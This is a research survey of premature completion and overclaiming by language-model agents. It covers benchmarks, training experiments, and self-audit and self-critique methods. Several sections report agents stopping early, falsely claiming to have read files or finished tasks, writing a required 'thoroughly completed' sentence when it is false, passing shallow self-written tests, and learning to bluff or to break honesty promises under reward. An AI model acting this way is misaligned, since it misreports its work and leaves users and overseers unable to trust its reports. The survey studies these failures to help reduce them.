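# Self-audit checklists and exploration drives against premature task completion in language-model agents

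## What premature completion is and where a check can be added

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a message, sees the result, and repeats until it decides to stop. Premature completion happens when an agent stops before finishing the required work, even though it could have continued. Often the agent also reports that the task is done, so the person who set the task finds the missing work later or not at all.

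Developers and researchers have tried two kinds of remedy that affect an agent's decision to stop. A self-audit checklist is a written list of requirements or questions that the agent must go through before finishing. An exploration drive is an instruction, a software component or a training reward that makes the agent seek new information before it settles on an answer.

### The loop and the stop action

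For example, a developer asks an agent to make a small change to a shop's program that exports orders to a spreadsheet file. The agent must add an option to export only the orders since a given date, make the program reject a malformed date with a clear error message, write tests for both behaviours, and describe the option in the manual.

The run starts when the harness, the software around the model, puts the developer's instruction into the model's input, together with standing rules and a list of tools. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools of OpenHands, a widely used harness for coding agents. One runs shell commands, one views and edits files, one keeps a list of tasks, and one, named `finish`, signals that the task is complete.

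The model writes an action, such as a command that lists the files. The harness executes the command and appends its output, called the observation, to the model's input. After receiving the file names, the model opens the export program, edits it, runs the existing tests and reads their output. Each pass through the loop adds one action and one observation. The agent's only information about the shop's code comes from the instruction and these observations.

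The loop ends when the model takes a stop action. The model can call `finish` or, in many harnesses, write a message with no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the turn. Such a message does no harm in a conversation, because the developer reads it and answers "go on". In an unattended run nobody answers, so even a question ends the work.

### Four ways to fall short

Suppose the agent adds the date option, sees the old tests pass and calls `finish` without adding the error message, the new tests or the manual entry. This is premature completion. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines "premature termination" in much the same way and also lists its opposite, in which an agent keeps executing steps after the task is complete.

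An agent can also complete every item on the list but get one wrong, for example if the new filter drops orders placed on the given date itself. A grader that only runs tests fails both this agent and one that stops early, so a low benchmark score alone is not evidence of early stopping.

Overclaiming is a fault in the agent's report. For example, the agent says in its last message that all tests pass, but the run's log contains no test command after the final edit. Overclaiming can accompany either of the failures above, or even work that happens to be correct.

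Finally, the agent may run out of budget if the harness limits it to a fixed number of actions, tokens or hours. A larger budget might have let that agent finish, but it wouldn't help an agent that quit with actions left.

### How often agents finish early

The clearest count comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), a set of 47 simulated patient-advocacy cases. The agent works for a patient who needs, for example, a replacement for a broken walker, and it must find out who pays, who can write the prescription and who delivers. Insurers, clinics and suppliers hold most of this information, and the agent must first discover them. Program code, not a language model, decides whether a run reached every required outcome. A verifier program also showed that all the outcomes in every case can be reached within the limit of 150 actions, so any work an agent left unfinished was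 possible to complete.

Fourteen models ran each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Of the 1,053 runs that fell short, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called `finish` with required work unfinished, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Only 3% of these 744 runs contained no operation (an action that changes the simulated world), so nearly all the agents that finished early had begun making changes. All 87 incomplete runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit, while Inkling reached it in 54% of its runs. The agents' own summaries were often wrong about whether a run was complete. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the required outcomes.

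In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much looser work. They built 100 research tasks from published papers, mostly open questions, and asked each agent to start with a hypothesis, search the literature, run and analyze an experiment, write a report, and review that report. Eight harness-model pairings each attempted every task once. One run by Qwen3.7-Max lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote down a hypothesis, an alternative it had rejected, and the result that would prove the hypothesis wrong. It then announced that it was stopping and added "Ready for your next instruction". It had written no code, and the file meant to hold its findings was empty.

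Two other runs from the same study lie close to the boundaries drawn above. In one, the agent stopped early. It started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results, and asked what to focus on next. The harness treated this as the end of the run and killed the job. In the other, the agent had a usable simulation, decided that its metric was flawed, and kept rebuilding until the harness killed the task with nothing delivered. Fei and colleagues describe this agent as having burned its whole budget, and a reminder to keep going would probably have made the run worse.

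The researchers count premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs, or 16.1%. This figure is less certain than the one for patient advocacy. A judge agent assigned the labels, which matched those of human experts fairly well on 50 sample runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, the researchers treat the group of patterns that includes premature termination as less certain than the rest. Their definition is also narrower, since it describes giving up at the first sign of friction. All runs had limits on time and tokens, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed.

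The rate ranges from 6 runs in 100 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 44 in 100 for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini was the only model run in the Codex harness, which may have caused some of those 44. Among the six models run in the Claude Code harness, the range is 6 to 23 in 100.

Older data show even larger differences. In tests published in December 2025, Ding and colleagues gave an agent a requirements document of about 18,800 tokens and an empty folder. The agent had to produce a complete Python library that would pass the original project's hidden tests. The 104 tasks had no turn limit. The rates below are a year old and come from models their makers have since replaced.

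| Model | Called `finish` in under 100 turns | Never called `finish` | Average turns | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

The first column is based on the number of turns, not on whether work remained, so it can include a small library finished quickly and correctly. The second combines agents that stopped to wait for a user with agents that hit a system timeout. The case studies suggest that GPT-5 was waiting, since it would set up part of the library and ask whether to proceed. Long runs did not guarantee success either. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns and passed 22.7% of the tests, barely more than GPT-5.

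Ding and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen3-Thinking is prone to what they call "hallucination of verification". Thinking models write out long reasoning before they act, and such a model may conclude from its reasoning that its code is correct instead of running the code to check. Some of their data fit this hypothesis. Qwen3-Thinking made 2.3 file edits for every shell command, against 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, and it never used the task list. Qwen3-Instruct, the non-thinking version, averaged 213 turns. However, this is only one pair of thinking and non-thinking models, and nobody tested the mechanism directly.

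A later result counts against this hypothesis. When Vasudevan and colleagues lowered the reasoning setting of two models, the share of runs that reached all outcomes fell from 38% to 26% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52% to 44% for Muse Spark 1.2. They measured completion rather than early stopping, so the hypothesis could still be true in some form.

### Where a remedy can act

The developer could intervene at four places in the export job. The easiest is the opening instruction, where the developer could add a sentence telling the agent to reread the message and confirm each of the four items before finishing. The drawback is that dozens of observations may separate that sentence from the moment the agent decides whether to finish. Fei and colleagues instructed their research agents in the opening prompt to work through six stages in order and not just "compute one number and stop", but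 the Qwen run above still ended after the first stage. In BABA-Bench, the brief for the broken walker tells the agent not to stop at finding equipment or starting a request. None of the 42 runs on that case reached every required outcome, though some may have hit the action limit.

Every patient-advocacy agent also saw the title and summary of a short guide called "Close the Loop", which warns against reporting a task complete based only on a promise. No comparison group worked without the guides, so their effect on early stopping is unknown. A rough comparison is possible for a related guide on obtaining the patient's consent. Permission errors occurred in 29% of runs where the agent opened that guide and 39% of runs where it did not. Agents chose whether to open it, so the difference may partly be because careful agents were more likely to do so.

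The second place for a check is when the agent tries to stop. The harness can catch the `finish` call and, before ending the run, prompt the agent for the file or test output showing that each of the four requirements is met. This exit check comes just as the agent is judging whether the task is complete, but its effect depends on what must happen after the agent answers. In the study by Fei and colleagues, the last stage was a review in which the agent had to name the weakest point of its own report. In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a severe flaw and delivered the work without correcting it.

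In one of those runs, an agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but its abstract still opened with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. Retraining the network would have taken almost no resources, but the review instructions only required the agent to write down the criticism, not to fix the problem. Fei and colleagues suggest that the harness could reject such a report until either the result or the claim changes.

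The third place for a check is a record kept during the work. In the export job, this could be a list of the four requirements with a status beside each, which the agent updates as it goes and can see when it considers stopping. The record's contents matter, because even a detailed one can omit what remains to be done. In the patient-advocacy tests, the software rebuilt a case file after every action with the facts found so far, their sources, the results of past actions and the number of actions left. The file left out the required outcomes because they were part of the test, so an agent could see what it had done but had to infer what remained from the brief. In the library-building tests, models that used the task list more often also scored higher (a correlation of 0.71), but with so few models, that may only mean that better models keep lists.

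The last place to add a check is training. If a model attempts thousands of similar tasks and is rewarded only when it meets every requirement, training discourages it from stopping after the first. The reward can also favour exploring before editing. This approach needs no reminder in the prompt, but developers who use the finished model cannot adjust the training.

A checklist and an exploration drive can each enter at more than one of these places, but they try to change different parts of the stopping decision. The checklist targets the judgement that the work is done. In the export job, it would catch the forgotten manual entry, because the instruction states that requirement and the agent only has to compare its work with it. Now suppose that a second program, which runs every night, calls the same export function and breaks when the function changes. An agent that never opened that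 program can honestly tick all four requirements and still leave the shop with a broken nightly report. An exploration drive targets how much the agent knows when it judges, and would send it to search for everything that uses the function before it settles on a design. Fei and colleagues make the same point about research. A harness can act on a flaw that the agent has written down, but if the agent never considered a second hypothesis, the record contains nothing to compare the first one with.

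Missing knowledge seems to be the larger problem in patient advocacy. Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended below the action limit, 688 still lacked at least one required fact, document or status. Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a verified route through each case, listing the steps and the evidence each one needs. The share of runs reaching all outcomes rose from 38% to 97% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 52% to 98% for Muse Spark 1.2. They conclude that the main problem is finding the route, and the large gains strongly support this. But a written route also shows the agent which steps are still open, and some of the gain may come from that. The experiment did not include a run with only the list of required outcomes and no directions for reaching them, which would help to separate the two effects.

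## OverclaimBench: how often agents claim work they did not do

Some of the patient-advocacy agents that wrongly claimed completion may have made an honest mistake, because they had no list of the required outcomes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the doubt about whether a false claim is an honest mistake. In its test suite, OverclaimBench, an agent is asked to review a folder of files, and its tool calls show which files it read. If the agent read from 41 files but reports having read 100, its own input contains the evidence that the claim is false.

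### The five reviews

Each task asks for a one-page brief on a folder that contains a few planted defects.

| Task | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service can ship | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next sprint from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

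In the infrastructure task, for example, a fraud alarm has its response switched off. Before running any agents, Smyth and colleagues listed the exact lines an agent must see to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the files containing those lines reports the defect, and that it reports nothing once the defect is removed. Every folder fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested.

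Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counts as touched if at least one line that appears in no other file reached the agent through a tool's output. Listing the file's name is not enough. When a run missed at least one file, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of untouched files and chose one of three labels:

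- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
- **Omission:** the agent left the gap unmentioned but made no explicit claim to have read everything.
- **Overclaim:** the agent explicitly claimed to have read files that it had not touched.

Smyth and colleagues use "misleading" to cover both omissions and overclaims. The judge gave the same label all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, so it was consistent but not necessarily right.

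Every prompt also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that skipped files could have said so by adding a sentence to an answer it already had to write.

### What the agents reported

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. Although agents were asked for a self-report, the simplest form of self-audit, they gave a misleading one in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

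On the proof task, one Claude Sonnet 5 run touched one of 240 files but reported that it had read them all in full. A Claude Opus 5 run on the same task honestly reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap. Omissions can be harder to spot. A GPT-5.6-terra run correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but compiling a file does not show the agent its contents, and the agent had seen text from only 136 of the modules.

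| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |

Overclaiming runs missed defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that touched every file. This was because agents left evidence unread, rather than because they made a false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them came from the proof task, where defects are hard to notice. But users who are told about a gap, such as 113 unread proofs, know where to look next, which they would not if the agent had claimed the review was complete.

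Opening every file did not guarantee a real check either. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly, which hid the error, and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text, but they have not tested this. If they are right, an agent could tick "I checked each proof" on a list without recognising that it had not done so.

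How much reading a one-page brief requires is debatable. A competent engineer might search a repository for risky patterns and skip the rest, so an omission is sometimes a fair summary of sensible work. This doesn't excuse the 409 explicit overclaims, which make up 35.9% of all runs. The count of touched files also overstates how much the agents read, since in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

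### More reading, same reporting

Smyth and colleagues then ran 1,200 further reviews to test the effect of delegation. Six Claude and GPT models did the five tasks and were told either to hand substantial parts of the work to subagents (helper agents that report back to the main one) or to do everything alone. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 to 195 of 600.

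However, 93.8% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, compared with 80.7% when agents worked alone. The increase came from the Claude models. The three GPT models' rates were above 90% under both instructions.

Users were still better off overall, because misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 in 600 runs. Selection may also explain part of the higher percentage. If the agents most inclined to admit a gap used their helpers to close it, the remaining incomplete runs would contain a smaller share of honest reports, even though no agent had become less honest. Even so, getting agents to do more of the work did not visibly improve the accuracy of their reports when they fell short.

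The rates do not apply to agent work in general. The benchmark has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by trying versions on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. They also chose large folders with scattered evidence, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaiming.

### Reports from real projects

In November, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) published *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which analyzed 435 reports of ordinary work from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the records of the work that preceded it, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%).

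In one case, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed change waiting for approval. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. The agent found the mistake only after the user pointed out that the pull request still showed conflicts.

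This 37% is broader than the overclaiming measured by OverclaimBench because it includes wrong counts and technical explanations that go beyond the evidence. Many of the agents may also have had no sign that they were wrong. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The sessions come from developers of public projects who chose to share their logs, so the results may not hold for company projects.

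Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of finding such claims, both using GPT-6 Astra with access to the records. A plain request to find unfaithful claims caught 59.7% of them. A procedure that checked each claim against known types of error caught 87.0%, with fewer false alarms. The two procedures differed in other ways, so the list of error types may not explain the whole improvement. The model was also checking another agent's report, which may be easier than checking its own.

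### Does training reward the appearance of success?

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt proposed an explanation for both early stopping and overclaiming. Greenblatt calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking" and suggests that reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well in earlier attempts, has rewarded work that looks finished, especially on tasks that are hard to grade.

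The evidence is Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on large and difficult tasks. Opus 4.5 would skip the harder parts of a task and then report that the task was done. Greenblatt once asked it to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed trivially. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

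Greenblatt also tried several of the remedies this reference examines. The agent often ignored a written instruction to work thoroughly and resist stopping early. An exit checklist helped somewhat, but the agent would fix a few problems and skip the remaining steps. Greenblatt then added a hook that blocked the exit until the agent wrote a set sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. Mentioning a budget gave the agent an excuse to stop. A review by a second agent helped further, although the first agent's write-up could mislead the reviewer.

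The full combination mostly worked for Opus 4.5, but it made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to do more harm than good. Greenblatt guesses that this was because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Greenblatt ran no controlled comparison, so these are one experienced user's impressions.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide experimental evidence that a reward of this kind can teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a small model sees a Python function and decides whether it has a bug. The answer "correct" earns a reward *b* with no check. The answer "buggy" earns *r*, but only if the model also supplies an input on which the function really fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If a fraction *p* of the model's attempts to find such an input succeed before training, an honest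 attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should then survive when

*pr* / *b* > 1.

For one of the code models *p* was 0.735, so the reward for an honest attempt had to be about 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They count honesty as collapsed when the model answers honestly on at most 20% of the items where bluffing was possible. No run above the threshold ended in collapse. In six conditions they also found a reward ratio low enough that every run collapsed, even though the model could still earn rewards for honest attempts.

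The threshold shifts during training. Practice raises *p*, so a run that starts slightly below 1 can recover if the model improves quickly enough. Correct functions also push the model towards answering "correct", which raises the threshold early on, so some runs just above 1 bluffed more at first and became honest later. In one of the logic conditions, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after honesty had collapsed, so the model had kept the information it no longer reported.

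"The task is finished" resembles "the function is correct", because an agent can easily say it and a grader may be unable to refute it. The experiment makes Greenblatt's mechanism credible, but it used short problems and a reward deliberately designed to favor bluffing. It cannot show how companies trained their agents. Some evidence on that comes from Smyth and colleagues, who note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

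### Does the agent stop where it thinks the grader will?

While training coding agents, Fu (*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, 2026) saw them reason about which tests an evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy tests, and stop as soon as those passed. Fu cites an extreme example from research at Google DeepMind, in which an agent writes a test for an empty list and then a function that always returns an empty list. The agent doesn't tamper with the grader, but it treats passing the shallow check it expects as finishing the task.

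This differs slightly from Greenblatt's view that most of the behaviour comes from habits the agent never states. Fu reports that forcing the agent to loop again or giving it better training examples helps a lot, but gives no counts.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that models act on beliefs about their grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

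A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. In this run, at least, the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. But obeying the imagined grader here meant completing the task dishonestly. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether an agent stops sooner when it expects a shallow check, so that part of Fu's account is still supported by observation rather than experiment.

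### Short training runs and full context windows

An agent trained only on short runs has had little chance to learn that continuing can lead to better results. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which such training led agents to stop early even though they could have continued. These studies give direct experimental support to the short-horizon explanation of early stopping, but they don't explain why an agent would then claim to have read every file.

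Agents may also learn to finish before they run out of context. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before it reached its context limit. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens and tended to declare tasks finished at around 500,000 to 700,000. Training may have penalised long answers, or used harnesses that ended a run at the limit, so that finishing early scored better.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested a form of this behaviour that developers call "context anxiety". They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles that fit well within the models' limits. Models sometimes gave up, writing that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When models expressed this worry, they overestimated the tokens involved by about 24%,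 while in other attempts they underestimated them by 19%. The models made these estimates after each attempt, so the overestimate could be a result of giving up rather than its cause.

The training experiment is more persuasive. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model on correct solutions without such worry. On five-disk puzzles, a size the model had not trained on, the rate of worried statements fell from 28% to 12%. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, which is only two more puzzles out of 30. When they trained on all correct solutions, including worried ones, accuracy dropped to 46.7%. So training examples can strengthen or weaken the habit, though answering a puzzle in one go is very different from agent work.

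*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) studies models that can compact their context by replacing earlier material with something shorter. Kimi K3 typically first compacted its context when it was 29% full, but waited until about 84% when instructed to consider compacting only at 85%. Some models evidently treat context as scarcer than it is, and a one-sentence instruction can change that, although compacting early is different from stopping early.

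Context limits are a poor explanation for much of the overclaiming on OverclaimBench. The 100 files in the security audit total about 17,400 tokens, less than 4% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. Yet one Claude Fable 5 run accessed only 41 of them, claimed to have read the full source, and missed all four defects.

### Training models to admit failure

Training might make reports more honest as well as less honest. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting that it had failed. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. We can't tell whether the training helped, because there is no GPT-5.6 model trained without it for comparison. Unlike the training tasks, the reviews could be completed, so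 an agent may not have treated an unfinished one as a failure it should admit.

Developers also cannot assume that honest reporting will survive training that does not reward it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already admitted many of its failures on arithmetic puzzles and trained it 20 separate times with a reward that depended only on solving the puzzle. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten of them admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often.

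False claims of success earned nothing in this experiment, yet honesty still drifted, sometimes up and sometimes down. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment did reward false claims, and honesty collapsed whenever the honest alternative earned too little. Rewarding only verified results may therefore remove the incentive to make false claims without making honest reports dependable. Feng and colleagues reduced the drift by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The small models then reported their failures more consistently but solved fewer puzzles.

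## Reflexion and Self-Refine: the first self-critique loops

In March 2023, two groups published methods that today's exit checks and checklists resemble. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own draft. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed a task writes itself a note and tries again. Neither method trains the model. Both groups reported large gains, but researchers soon disagreed about what caused them. The disagreement matters for premature completion because an agent that decides it has finished is also judging its own work.

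### Self-Refine: draft, feedback, revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use a single model with three prompts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The same model reads the task and the draft and writes feedback. Examples in the prompt show it how to name the faulty passage and propose a concrete change.
3. If the feedback asks for no further change, or the loop has reached its limit of four rounds, the loop returns the latest draft.
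4. Otherwise the model writes a new draft, with all earlier drafts and feedback in its input, and goes back to step 2.

If M is the model, *x* the task, *y*ₜ the draft in round *t* and *f*ₜ the feedback on it, then

*f*ₜ = M(*x*, *y*ₜ) and *y*ₜ₊₁ = M(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, …, *y*ₜ, *f*ₜ).

Apart from the fixed prompts, the model's only input is the task and its own earlier text. In one example, the task is to write a program that sums the numbers from 1 to *N*. The first draft adds them one at a time. The model then generates feedback that this is slow and that the program could use the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which the second draft uses.

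The model received no feedback except its own in any of the seven main tests. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | Preference of a GPT-4 judge | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Reply in a conversation | Preference of a GPT-4 judge | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Invent an acronym | Preference of a GPT-4 judge | 30.4% | 56.0% |
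| Make code readable | Well-named variables, according to GPT-4 | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Speed up a program | Programs optimized | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Write text using 20–30 given words | Words included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Solve school mathematics problems | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The judge may have overestimated some of these gains. In a blind comparison of conversation replies, the researchers preferred the refined reply 47.6% of the time and the original 19.7%, with no preference in the rest.

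Mathematics scores hardly improved because the model rarely detected its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of solutions, although only about 75% were right. When GPT-3.5 could revise only its wrong answers, its score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%. Among 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics, 94% failed because of faulty feedback and only 6% because the model didn't carry out good advice.

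### Reflexion: attempt, signal, reflection, new attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, designed their loop for agents that act in an environment:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the harness records its actions and observations.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often simply as a success or a failure.
3. If the evaluator accepts the attempt, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise a model reads the record and the score and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do differently.
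5. The harness adds the reflection to a memory that usually holds one to three of them, resets the environment, and starts a new attempt with the memory in the agent's input.

One task in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, is to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent searches the drawers, finds a mug on desk 1, carries it to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. After the failure signal, it writes a note saying that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. The note contains both a plan and a fact about the room that the agent learned by acting.

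The feedback differed from task to task:

| Task | Feedback | Baseline | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, 134 chores | Environment reports completion; a rule flags repeated actions or more than 30 actions | about 75% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, questions that require searching Wikipedia | Comparison with the reference answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | Results of tests the model wrote | 80% | 91% |
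| MBPP, short Python functions | Results of tests the model wrote | 80% | 77% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | Compiler messages and results of tests the model wrote | 60% | 68% |

The AlfWorld runs used GPT-3, and the other rows used GPT-4. The AlfWorld baseline also had repeated attempts, so more tries alone do not explain that gain, but the coding baselines had only one attempt.

The drop on MBPP is an early example of a self-check that caused an agent to stop too soon. The agent submitted its program once the program passed the agent's own tests. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Fu watched coding agents rely on the same kind of signal when they wrote a few easy tests and then stopped.

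An experiment on the 50 Rust problems measured the effects of testing and reflection separately. An agent that reflected without running tests solved 52%, fewer than the 60% it solved without the loop. Shinn and colleagues explain that it could not tell when its program was correct and kept making harmful edits. An agent that saw test results but wrote no reflection stayed at 60%. Only combining tests with reflection helped, although a difference of 8 points is only four problems.

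Reflexion also did not significantly improve results on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a customer's request. The researchers ended the test after four attempts per request because the reflections were not helping. They concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration. A reflection can only draw on what the agent has already seen, a limitation that exploration drives try to address.

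Developers still use the Reflexion loop. The agents in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keep up to three reflections in memory, as the original did.

### Gains that depended on knowing the answer

On HotpotQA, Reflexion's agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the reference, and it retried only the questions it had got wrong. An agent doing real work has no reference answer to check against. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much this feedback mattered. They let models revise their answers for up to two rounds. In one condition, revision stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference, and in the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

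| Model and test | First answer | Revision with reference | Revision without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The reference keeps correct answers from being changed and shows the model when to try another answer. The second effect is strong on multiple-choice tests such as the common-sense questions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, point out that even a very simple program can solve a question with *n* options after *n* − 1 criticisms by never repeating an answer.

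Without the reference answer, GPT-3.5 sometimes abandoned a correct answer. One problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when told to review its answer and "find problems", it reported a mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one. The wording of such prompts matters. With a neutral prompt to verify whether its answer was correct, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. But the same prompt lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds.

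Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in Self-Refine's test of writing with 20–30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all the words, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. With that prompt, revision had raised the share of words ChatGPT used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, the first draft used 81.8% of the words, and adding the Self-Refine loop reduced this to 75.1%. A self-audit checklist could appear to work for the same reason if it states requirements that the opening instruction left out. A fair test also gives those requirements to the agents without the checklist.

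A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence up to May 2024 that a prompted model could correct itself in general tasks using only its own feedback. The exception is tasks that break into easily checked parts. For instance, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. The survey also shows that the objection applies only to Reflexion's HotpotQA test, which used the reference answers. Reflexion's coding and household agents used signals that a working agent could obtain.

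### Wrong approvals and wrong rejections

Planning puzzles can be used to test how well a model judges its own work, because a program can check whether each plan is valid. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, used Blocksworld, where a plan must move blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in one attempt. When a second GPT-4 call checked each plan, for up to 15 rounds, it solved 55, and the second call had approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans. When a program did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved 88.

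The loop probably contributed to that high rate. In the later study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted only 64 of 345 invalid Blocksworld plans (19%), but a loop that ends at the first approval gives the checker a new chance to make this mistake in every round. If the mistakes were independent, a checker with a 19% error rate would approve at least one of four invalid plans more than half the time. An agent that repeatedly checks whether it is done, and stops the first time it concludes that it is, runs the same risk.

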